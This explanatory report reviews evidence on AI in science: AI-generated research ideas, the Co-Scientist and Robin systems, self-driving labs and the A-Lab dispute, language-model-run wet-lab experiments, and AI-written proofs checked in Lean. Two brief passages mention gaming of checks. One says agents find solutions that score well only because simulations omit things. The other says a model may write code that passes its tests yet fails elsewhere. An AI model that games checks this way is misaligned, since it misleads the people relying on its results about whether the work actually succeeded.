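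In the 2025 study, 43 researchers each carried out one of these ideas, drawn at random from a topic they knew. Of the ideas, 24 came from AI and 19 from people, and the researchers did not know which. They spent 103 hours each on average, then handed in their code and a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the results, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. Average scores out of 10 were:

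| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

AI ideas scored higher than human ideas on all four measures before anyone tried them, and lower on all four afterwards. The final human lead could be chance, since none of the differences is statistically significant when each project is counted once. Most of the differences become significant when all 181 reviews are counted separately, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent. The evidence that AI ideas' scores fell more than human ideas' scores is stronger, since that difference is significant on every measure.

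The people who carried out the ideas don't seem to have caused the fall. They made about three changes per project for both kinds of idea, all to experimental details. In six AI projects they replaced a costly evaluation by human judges with an automatic one, but the result holds without those six. They spent less time on AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for human ideas, but reviewers rated the code equally good and the execution about equally faithful to the original ideas.

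Si and colleagues think the reviewers were judging different things before and after the experiments. Beforehand, reviewers often assumed that a method would work, and one admitted that the paper's merit depended entirely on the results. Afterwards, they could see whether the method worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that almost nobody had mentioned at the idea stage.

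The most important finding for ranking is that the first scores predicted the second poorly. The correlation was weak on most measures. For excitement about AI ideas, it was moderately negative, so a laboratory that picked the AI ideas experts found most exciting would probably have got less exciting results than one that picked at random.

People contributed a lot to the AI projects. They chose the topics, limited the ideas to prompting techniques that someone could try within three months, and ran all the experiments. Si and colleagues dropped one project because the idea was so vague that the researcher would have had to invent the method. The agent built on papers it had retrieved. Its lead in novelty disappeared once reviewers saw the finished work.

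The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and today's models may well produce better ideas. But the experts' poor predictions would be a problem for ideas from any source.

### Google's AI co-scientist

Co-Scientist, a Google system built on Gemini, proposes hypotheses and tests them through debate rather than experiment. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, describes the steps. A scientist enters a research goal. One agent reads the literature and writes hypotheses, and another reviews them. A ranking agent then runs debates between pairs of hypotheses and gives each an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players by whom they beat. Other agents group similar hypotheses and revise the top-ranked ones. The last agent collects recurring criticisms and adds them to all the agents' instructions for the next round.

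Over 203 research goals, the Elo ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses kept rising as the system ran for longer. But these ratings come from the system's own debates, so part of the rise could mean only that the hypotheses got better at persuading a language model. On 11 biomedical goals, experts ranked the answers of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this is only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ordering. The experts rated its ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. According to the paper, larger studies are needed before anyone can draw reliable conclusions.

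Laboratory tests followed in three areas. For acute myeloid leukaemia, Co-Scientist searched 2,300 approved drugs for new uses. Oncologists picked five of its top 30 candidates, and three of these reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish. All three already had some supporting evidence. One, the melanoma drug binimetinib, had been through a phase II leukaemia trial with limited success, and Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier in treatment.

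The team then asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. Co-Scientist's output rated this hypothesis moderately novel and noted that others had already explored blocking the protein that KIRA6 targets. The paper emphasises that one leukaemia cell line responded at 10 nanomolar, an eighteenth of the 180 nanomolar that affected non-cancerous control cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose strong enough for those would have harmed the control cells first.

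Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) describes how the Stanford geneticist Gary Peltz used the system to look for treatments for liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. In PsyPost's *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, the researchers say they gave it a single prompt. Experts took its three top-ranked hypotheses, each about a different target, and drugs for two of the targets reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is an approved cancer treatment. ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025) repeats a critic's complaint that people had already studied the drugs for this purpose. A second-hand remark on a blog is weak evidence. If it's true, the results could still be right, but the system came closer to retrieving a known idea than to discovering a new one.

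Hit rates of three out of five, one out of three and two out of three are all far higher than 2%, but we can't judge from them how good the ranking is, because the tests included no low-ranked or randomly chosen drugs for comparison. It is also much easier for a drug to act on cells in a dish than to help a patient.

In the best-known test, José Penadés's team at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA carry genes for antibiotic resistance between very different species of bacteria. Co-Scientist took two days to reach its top-ranked answer, that the DNA uses the tails of many different phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The team had already found this in experiments but had not published it. According to Imperial's article *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, the team had been thinking about the topic for more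 than ten years and deliberately chose a question it had already explored.

Comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the ten years Penadés's team took doesn't measure a speedup, because the team also did the experiments that showed the answer was right. Co-Scientist also had much of the answer to work from, in a 2023 paper by the team showing that these pieces of DNA take phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought the DNA could only take tails from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have reached the answer quickly because it didn't assume the restriction that the experts had taken for granted. A human newcomer might have done the same, but under Bayes' rule, a good prediction gets credit whether it came from insight or ignorance.

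### Robin and a drug for the eye

Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, also analyzes data, so that experimental results shape its next round of hypotheses. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness.

Starting from the name of the disease, Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause it, each with a laboratory test. A language model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal was to help cells at the back of the eye engulf and clear away debris, a process called phagocytosis. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked them in the same way. Researchers tested the top five, and one of them, Y-27632, helped the cells take up more material.

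Robin next suggested measuring which genes the drug switched on. The activity of one gene, for a pump that removes fats from cells, had tripled. In a second round, the researchers tested ten more of Robin's suggestions. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan that blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632. Ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold according to Robin's analysis, but only 1.75-fold according to a human analysis, which would make the drug much less promising. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that analysts have to choose which cells to count in this kind of experiment, and that their choices can change the conclusions.

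People picked the disease, did all the laboratory work and told Robin what kind of analysis to run. Specialists also had to word the analysis prompts carefully to get reliable answers. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments from the eye's light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. One paper Robin found had already shown that Y-27632 helps these cells engulf material, and others had shown that this process goes wrong in macular degeneration. Robin connected the two findings, much as Swanson connected fish oil and Raynaud's. *Liposome Encapsulation Enhances Ripasudil Therapeutic Efficacy Against Proliferative Vitreoretinal Diseases* describes separate work on the wet form of the disease, in which a drug screen picked out ripasudil because it suppressed a scarring process in the same type of cell.

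Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026) say in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the version in *Nature* adds a test in primary human cells, which come directly from donors. None of the tests involved patients. A reader of Blekhman's essay pointed out that nobody had checked whether Robin's ranking found better drugs than picking at random from its list. The reader suggested testing two or three low-ranked drugs alongside the top-ranked ones in each round. This would cost little and, over enough rounds, would measure the improvement in hit rate that the laboratory in the worked example needs.

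### Whose judgement, when data are sparse?

Agrawal and colleagues think human judgement will remain essential to science over the next ten years or so, especially where data are sparse. This judgement includes sensitivity to context, skill with analogies, and the ability to guess at causes. Just 20 existing ideas can be combined in more than a million ways (2²⁰ − 1), too many for anyone to examine. In a data-rich problem such as protein structure, a model can learn from past successes where to look. When there are few past successes, they argue, scientists have to use intuition to narrow the search and then recognise an explanation that is good enough.

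They support this with testimony from scientists. Einstein reported that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, which suggests that a system trained on text might miss something. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought scientists guess well partly because they stake their time, money and reputation on being right.

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*. They expect AI to excel at the "adjacent possible", meaning extensions and recombinations of existing knowledge, while humans reframe problems and decide which results matter. But they say that perhaps the overwhelming majority of papers belong to the adjacent possible. If so, only a small share of published research would need this kind of human judgement.

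Under Bayes' rule, the prior largely determines the answer when data are sparse but has little effect when data are plentiful, so people who started with different opinions end up agreeing as evidence accumulates. The claim that human judgement is indispensable therefore depends on experts having better priors than machines on questions where little evidence exists. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that this is a working assumption, and some evidence counts against it.

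Part of that evidence comes from the ARC puzzles in their own chapter. Each puzzle shows two or three examples of a coloured grid before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. They call this a quintessential case of abduction, and each puzzle deliberately gives little data. People find the puzzles easy, but AI did badly on them for a long time. By May 2025, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which search through possible solutions before answering, were doing much better. Agrawal and colleagues reply that grid puzzles are a narrow domain and that a gap would remain across the wider range of human judgement. They also concede that knowledge a scientist can't put into words is no obstacle in principle, since a neural network can hold it in its weights.

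Experts' prior beliefs can also be wrong. Mathematicians generally believed Erdős's unit-distance conjecture until an AI model found a counterexample, and Penadés's team had assumed a restriction that turned out not to exist. People noticed these two cases because the AI was right, so they don't show how often a machine does better by ignoring expert opinion. The study of 43 research ideas is better evidence, because the researchers chose ideas at random and followed them through to results. It found that experts were poor judges of which ideas would work.

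It also gives some support to the other side. Human ideas scored almost as high for novelty, excitement and effectiveness after the experiments as before, so the people who proposed them may have had a better sense of what was feasible than the AI agent did. In the leukaemia and liver experiments, experts chose which of Co-Scientist's suggestions to test, so the results can't separate the system's judgement from theirs. To separate the two, experts and a current model would have to rank the same untested ideas independently, and a laboratory would have to test some from the top, middle and bottom of each list.

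## Designing and running experiments

Neither experts nor language models can reliably predict which ideas will work, so laboratories have to test them. Some experiments settle a question at once while others barely change what anyone believes, and statisticians can estimate in advance how much an experiment is likely to change those beliefs.

### Expected information gain

Suppose a laboratory's cell cultures keep dying because one of eight ingredients is contaminated, and all eight are equally likely to be the cause. Information theory measures this uncertainty in bits. For n equally likely possibilities it is log₂ n, which here is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no tests that each halve the list would find the bad ingredient. (When the possibilities have unequal probabilities p, the formula is −Σ p log₂ p.)

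The *expected information gain* of an experiment is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it. The researchers could grow a culture with fresh supplies of four of the ingredients. If the cells live, the bad ingredient is one of those four, and if they die, it is one of the other four. Either result reduces the possibilities from eight to four, which is a drop from 3 bits of uncertainty to 2, so the expected gain is 1 bit.

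If the researchers replace only one ingredient, there is a 1 in 8 chance that the cells live and the search is over. Otherwise the cells die, leaving seven possibilities, or 2.81 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty afterwards is 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, down from 3, so the gain is only 0.54 bits. Checking the ingredients one at a time takes 4.4 cultures on average, compared with three when each culture halves the list.

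Noise matters as much as the choice of test. If each culture has a 10% chance of giving the wrong result, the gain from the four-and-four test falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, about the same as the gain from an error-free test of a single ingredient.

*Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces the use of this measure for choosing experiments back to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. The gain is never negative on average, but a single result can leave researchers less certain, for instance by contradicting something they were nearly sure of.

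*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes the general procedure. Researchers assign a probability to each hypothesis and build a model that simulates the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis. A program then finds the experiment with the highest expected gain, the laboratory runs it, and the researchers use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities before the next round. Finding the best experiment takes a lot of computing because the program must calculate the updated probabilities for every outcome it simulates. With the basic method, halving the error takes about eight times as much computing, compared with four times for an ordinary simulated average. Newer methods need much less computing.

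Computing power doesn't help if the true explanation is missing from the list. If a faulty incubator is killing the cells, every culture dies, and the halving procedure wrongly identifies a harmless ingredient as the cause. Rainforth and colleagues accept that the method is only as good as the model, and that rules of thumb can work better when nobody can build an accurate model.

### Bayesian optimisation

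Laboratories often care less about which hypothesis is true than about finding a good recipe, such as the mixture of metals that makes the best catalyst. *Bayesian optimisation* is a standard way to search for one:

1. Run a few experiments, often chosen at random, and fit a statistical model to the results. The usual model, a Gaussian process, gives a predicted result for every untested recipe and a margin of uncertainty, which is small near recipes already tested and large far from them.
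2. Score the untested recipes by how promising and how uncertain they are, and choose the one with the best score.
3. Run that experiment.
4. Add the result to the data, refit the model and return to step 2.

One common score is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best result so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. Suppose the best yield so far is 70%. The model predicts 71% for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 65% for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 10. The expected improvement is 1.1 points for A and 2.0 for B, so the program tries B. B will probably do worse than A, but it has a fair chance of doing much better.

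*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran this procedure on a deliberately simple task. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water, measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths, and tried to match a target. Each campaign tested 48 mixtures one after another and took about four hours with nobody intervening. The team ran Bayesian optimisation on three targets, then gave the same targets to an AI agent that was based on Claude Opus 5 and could write and run its own analysis code. The agent saw only variables called x and y, so it didn't know that the task involved colour.

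Bayesian optimisation matched the first target on mixture 21 and the second on mixture 34, and never matched the third. The agent matched them on mixtures 10, 23 and 11 respectively. The comparison favoured the agent, because the optimiser had to start with 12 random mixtures. On two of the three targets, the agent finished before the optimiser would have chosen any mixture. The agent started with an equal mixture of all four liquids and then tried each liquid alone, as a sensible chemist might. A fairer comparison would give the optimiser the same start and repeat each campaign several times, since each method had only one attempt per target.

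### Self-driving laboratories

A *self-driving laboratory* connects this kind of software to robots that run the experiments the software chooses. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists the steps: represent what is known so far, select an experiment, turn it into instructions the equipment can follow, run it, analyse the data and repeat. Many laboratories now use language models to operate the equipment, so they don't have to write special software for each instrument. Errors are more serious here than in a chat, because a wrong command to a robot can break equipment or create a hazard.

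Such laboratories can save time by running experiments faster and by needing fewer of them. In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) review evidence on the number of experiments needed. They define the *acceleration factor* as the number of experiments a comparison strategy needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the algorithm needs. The most common comparison strategy is random choice. A random search needs 69 experiments for an even chance of hitting one of the best 1% of recipes, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. An acceleration factor of 6 would reduce that to about 12.

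The factors that Adesiji and colleagues found range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The factor tends to be higher when there are more ingredients or conditions to vary. It also depends on the target result. In one study of 3D structures designed to absorb impacts, comparing an algorithm with a systematic grid gives a factor of 18 if the target is the grid's best design and 56 if it is the algorithm's best design. Most of the benchmarks, including the one with a factor of 100, replay old data instead of running new experiments. Only about 40% of the self-driving laboratory papers in the review benchmarked their performance, and teams with disappointing factors have little reason to publish them.

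Chemists don't pick experiments at random, so a factor of 6 over random selection is not a task speedup of 6. The few comparisons with people show smaller gains. In a search for the best temperature for a reaction, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten. Another study gave 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimiser the same problem, which had ten dimensions. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, presumably because they could draw on some knowledge of chemistry that the optimiser lacked, so a laboratory that can afford only five experiments should rely on chemists. The optimiser was ahead by the 15th experiment, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

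Combining software with faster equipment can save more time. *The convergent laboratory* (2026), a review, describes a search for a catalyst that turns carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. Robots made the metal powders and tested 30 catalysts in two hours. The search took five weeks instead of an estimated 60. The twelvefold speedup depends on that estimate, since nobody carried out the 60-week search. The review credits the result less to automation than to a model that experts could inspect and edit during the search.

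### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley, California, is the best-known example of how fast such laboratories can work and what can go wrong. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it 58 target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so. Models trained on published recipes suggested up to five ways to make each one. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. When less than half of the product was the target, an algorithm used the failed reactions to suggest better recipes.

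In 17 days the A-Lab tried 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and reported making 41 of the 58 targets. Models that imitated published recipes supplied the successful recipes for 35 of those 41. The part of the system that learned from failed attempts improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had zero yield at first.

*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined each of the A-Lab's products and concluded that none was a new material. Part of the problem was that the predictions gave every element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two similar elements often share positions at random. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder. X-ray patterns of the ordered and disordered versions can look almost the same, and the A-Lab's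 software looked for evidence of its target without properly ruling out known alternatives.

In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later conceded part of this. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction system, not necessarily new to science, and changed the article to make this clear. They also re-examined the X-ray patterns by hand and reported that the system had been right about 36 of 40 compounds, with the other four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this new analysis, but it still conflicts with the judgement of Leeman and colleagues that the software had misidentified most of the products.

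Neither side disputes that the A-Lab's robots ran 355 experiments in 17 days. But the count of discoveries fell from 41 to somewhere between none and a few, because the lab could make powders faster than it could identify them.

### Experiments guided by language models

Language models can also design experiments, using their knowledge of the subject and past results. Three recent projects have measured how well this works in biology.

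In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to make proteins cheaply without living cells, by mixing DNA with the contents of broken-up bacteria and a long list of chemicals. GPT-5 designed the recipes, software rejected any that the robots couldn't carry out, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. The system tested about 29,500 recipes in six rounds over six months. Staff prepared and loaded the materials and wrote the robots' protocols.

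The baseline was another team's published recipe, which made a standard fluorescent protein for $698 per gram. The best new recipe cost $422 per gram, 40% less, and produced 27% more protein per litre. How much GPT-5 contributed to these gains is unclear. Costs and yields improved sharply in the fourth round, when the team had just given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the baseline, and had also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. Those two ingredients make up over 90% of the baseline's cost. The new recipes used less of both, but the protocol set the lower amounts for nearly every reaction, so GPT-5's contribution was mostly to find chemicals that kept yields high.

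Chemists or a Bayesian optimiser might have done as well with the same robots, but nobody tested this. The baseline figures came from a different laboratory. When the team used one of the new recipes to make 12 other proteins, only six were plentiful enough to detect with a standard test. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the results may not apply to other proteins.

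In the second project, people did the laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how GPT-5 tried to improve molecular cloning, in which biologists join pieces of DNA and put them into bacteria to be copied. Scientists at the company Red Queen Bio tested its suggestions against a standard commercial kit. The final method produced 79 times as many correct clones as the kit did from the same amount of DNA.

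Most of that gain came from a very simple change, which GPT-5 proposed in a single batch of 13 suggestions. Spinning the bacteria down and removing half of the liquid before adding the DNA made them 36 times as productive. GPT-5's more original idea, adding two proteins that help matching strands of DNA pair up, came after several rounds and improved the result by a factor of 2.6. Many of the other promising reactions did less well when the team retested them. This is common when a laboratory measures many options once each and picks the highest results, since some were high by luck.

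A 79-fold gain in clones also doesn't make research 79 times faster. A biologist who needs one correct clone may get it from the standard kit, and each attempt still takes a day or two. The gain matters most to someone building a library of millions of DNA variants. OpenAI doesn't expect the two-protein method to replace the standard one for most uses, because the standard one is simpler.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes the third project, in which two Claude models designed binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target protein, as many drugs do. The models ran existing protein-design programs for a day or two at a time and chose which designs to order. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 bound to their targets, and the models succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets.

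When Claude Mythos Preview worked on all the targets at once, 26.7% of its protein binder designs worked, and when it took the targets one at a time, 35.1% did. Anthropic compares these hit rates with 10 to 15% in a public collection of protein designs. At 12.5%, the middle of that range, a laboratory has to test an average of eight designs to find one binder, and at 26.7% it has to test fewer than four. But the collection covers other targets, and targets vary widely in difficulty, with hit rates for single targets ranging from 0 to 90%. A closer comparison is an earlier competition to design binders for the protein RBX1, in which 3.7% of the entries worked. Mythos Preview reached 40% on the same protein, although it may have benefited from work published after the competition.

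This is the kind of improvement in hit rate that the laboratory in the last section needed, and it probably came from both better selection and better designs. It also saved a specialist weeks of computer work. Testing the designs still took weeks, and finding a binder is only an early step in developing a drug.

### Predicting instead of measuring

AI saves researchers the most work when its predictions are good enough that nobody needs to do the experiment. The leading example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out that shape in a laboratory could take months or years. AlphaFold was trained on well over 100,000 shapes that experimenters had already worked out. It compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species, because positions that tend to change together are often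 in contact in the folded protein. It then predicts where the atoms go and estimates how accurate each part of the prediction is.

Biologists can now look up the rough shape of an ordinary protein, but they still measure protein structures experimentally. Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold, cites a 2025 analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group. The analysis found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, and that these were more likely to differ from known ones, possibly because predicted shapes make X-ray measurements easier to interpret. It also found that clinical papers were twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold. Ambitious laboratories may have adopted AlphaFold sooner, which would make both effects look larger than they are.

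Predicting protein shapes accurately solves one step in many projects but leaves their main problem unsolved. Someone developing a cancer drug may get the target protein's shape for free, but still has to find out whether blocking the protein helps patients and what else the drug does to them. Citations to a paper also don't show that its findings have led to a cure.

Prediction can add to the laboratory's work. Leeman and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has predicted up to 2.2 million new stable crystals. At the A-Lab's rate of 58 targets in 17 days, testing them all would take nearly 1,800 years.

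*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) recommends using simulations to filter ideas before physical tests, but not to replace the tests. Simulations leave things out, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that score well only because of what is missing. Records of past patients can also help filter ideas, but they show which things occur together, and it usually takes an experiment to show whether one causes the other. AlphaFold could replace many measurements because thousands of laboratories had spent decades making similar ones, and few other fields have such a collection.

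### What better design cannot shorten

Blekhman lists many of the delays in biomedical research. Cells have to grow. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and for some diseases the mice then have to grow old. Finding patients for a study takes years. Samples wait for busy instruments, and ethics boards, biosafety committees and university lawyers each add more delay.

Some of these waits are queues, which money and organisation can shorten. Blekhman describes a San Francisco company, Capable, that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system is AI. It also built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman takes this as evidence that the speedup came from the laboratory and not from AI, but it depends on both. Testing a drug within a day helps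 little if chemists need a month to come up with the next one.

Robots can help with some of the remaining work. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that automation is still mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that testing a theory about fundamental particles may require a machine like the Large Hadron Collider, which takes years to build and has many teams wanting to use it.

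Other waits are part of what the experiment measures. To find out whether a drug slows a disease over a year, researchers have to follow patients for a year. These waits added up for rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target protein and to design the molecule, and says it had a candidate drug by early 2021, about 18 months after choosing the protein. Safety studies and early trials then took another five and a half years.

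In the trial reported in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025), 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on the placebo. The results are promising, but each group had only 17 or 18 patients, and the disease progresses over years. Insilico dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial on September 9, 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

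If it does, the drug will have taken ten or eleven years, of which AI-assisted design took one and a half. Designing the molecule instantly would have brought the drug forward by 18 months at most. AI may already have made Insilico's design stage much faster than usual, but there isn't much more time to save there.

### Fewer and smaller experiments

Better design can still shorten the slow stages by reducing how many experiments a project needs and how big they have to be. Finding contamination by repeatedly halving the list of suspect ingredients takes fewer cultures than checking them one by one, and doubling the hit rate halves the number of proteins to test.

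The number of patients a clinical trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect. For the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement, a trial needs about 250 patients in each group if the improvement is a quarter of a standard deviation, but only about 63 if it is half a standard deviation. A better drug, or a better way of choosing patients who will respond to it, could therefore cut recruitment by three-quarters. Tomašev and colleagues see a risk in choosing patients this way, because each trial draws on a smaller pool of suitable patients as treatments become more personal. Finding even 63 of them may therefore take longer.

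Smaller trials also miss rare harms. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, doctors have to treat about 3,000 people. No trial design can avoid this unless the side effect can be predicted without the trial.

A method that needs fewer experiments can also take more time overall. Bayesian optimisation saves experiments by waiting for each result before choosing the next test. That worked well with food colouring, where each mixture took about five minutes. If each test were a three-month mouse study, the 21 mixtures that the optimiser needed for its first target would take more than five years, while a laboratory with enough mice could run 100 randomly chosen tests side by side in three months. Running experiments in batches, as Ginkgo did, is a compromise that takes more experiments but fewer rounds. A field with slow experiments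 therefore gains most from AI when it can run many of them at once.

For drugs, the larger benefit may be a higher success rate in trials. Each trial would take as long as before, but fewer patients and doctors would spend years on drugs that don't work.

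## Code, data analysis and proof, and the cost of checking them

AI has advanced fastest in work whose answers a computer can check. A computer can often test a program in seconds, and it can check a proof written in a formal language without a human reader, whereas a drug trial takes years to show whether an idea was right.

One reason is that when attempts are easy to check, it is worthwhile to make many of them. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a lemma on each attempt. In 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is over 99%, and a machine can pick it out from the failures with very little computation. A mathematician who needed an hour to judge each attempt would spend about 100 hours, on average, to find a correct one.

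The same check can also be used to train the model. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many problems, a program grades the answers, and training makes the kind of reasoning that succeeded more likely. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) used a version of Google's Gemini with extra reinforcement learning for long chains of reasoning and theorem proving.

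A machine check also means nobody has to trust the author. Few mathematicians would spend a month reading a long proof from a stranger, but they can accept one that a reliable checker has passed. But the check has to test the right thing. A model that learns to pass a set of software tests may write code that passes those tests and fails in other cases.

### Five mathematical results from 2026

In 2026 AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In some cases people did little more than pose the question, but in one a mathematician guided the search for months.

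The easiest result to check was the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, other polynomials can always undo the map. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved this in three or more dimensions. Computing the determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output is enough to confirm a counterexample, because no formula can undo a map that merges two points. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that this one is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. People had supplied the conjecture,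 and Tao helped explain the counterexample.

OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture took more work to check because it depends on a long argument rather than a short calculation. People posed the question and checked the argument.

In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. About 45% came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, probably no fast program can do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

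People seem to have done little to produce these results beyond choosing the problems. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that most of them came from a single prompt. Reading the papers took more effort. Even experts found most of them hard to read, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof, according to a post quoted by the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026).

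On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. VP ≠ VNP concerns two numbers computed from a square table, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas have the same terms, but the permanent adds them all while the determinant subtracts half of them. Computers can find determinants quickly, but the proofs show that for permanents, the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Both proofs come with Lean versions, as Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The clearest human contribution was again the question, which Leslie Valiant posed in the late 1970s.

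A person contributed much more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began the search in an easier setting, then directed it to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, and McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

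An earlier section suggested judging whether AI is multiplying a person's work or replacing it by asking whether a less skilled person would have got a worse result. A less skilled person would probably have done as well on most of the October papers but worse on the Riemann hypothesis, although nobody knows whether a single prompt would have worked there too.

Alpöge released his proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. Torres reports that written versions were more than 250,000 pages long. A referee reading 50 pages every working day would need about 20 years to finish, but the Lean community confirmed the proof in one day.

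### What Lean guarantees

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* does the final check, accepting a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and what came before. The result does not depend on whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, or on how convincing it looks.

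Writing formal proofs used to be so laborious that few mathematicians did it. Kevin Buzzard, who writes the Xena blog, was partway through formalising Fermat's Last Theorem when an Anthropic model completed the formalisation in September 2026. Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that this was the last unformalised theorem on a 20-year-old list of 100 challenges. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

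In November, Buzzard listed four questions to ask when somebody claims that Lean has checked an AI-written proof. Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement and not a different one? Does it depend on a bug in Lean?

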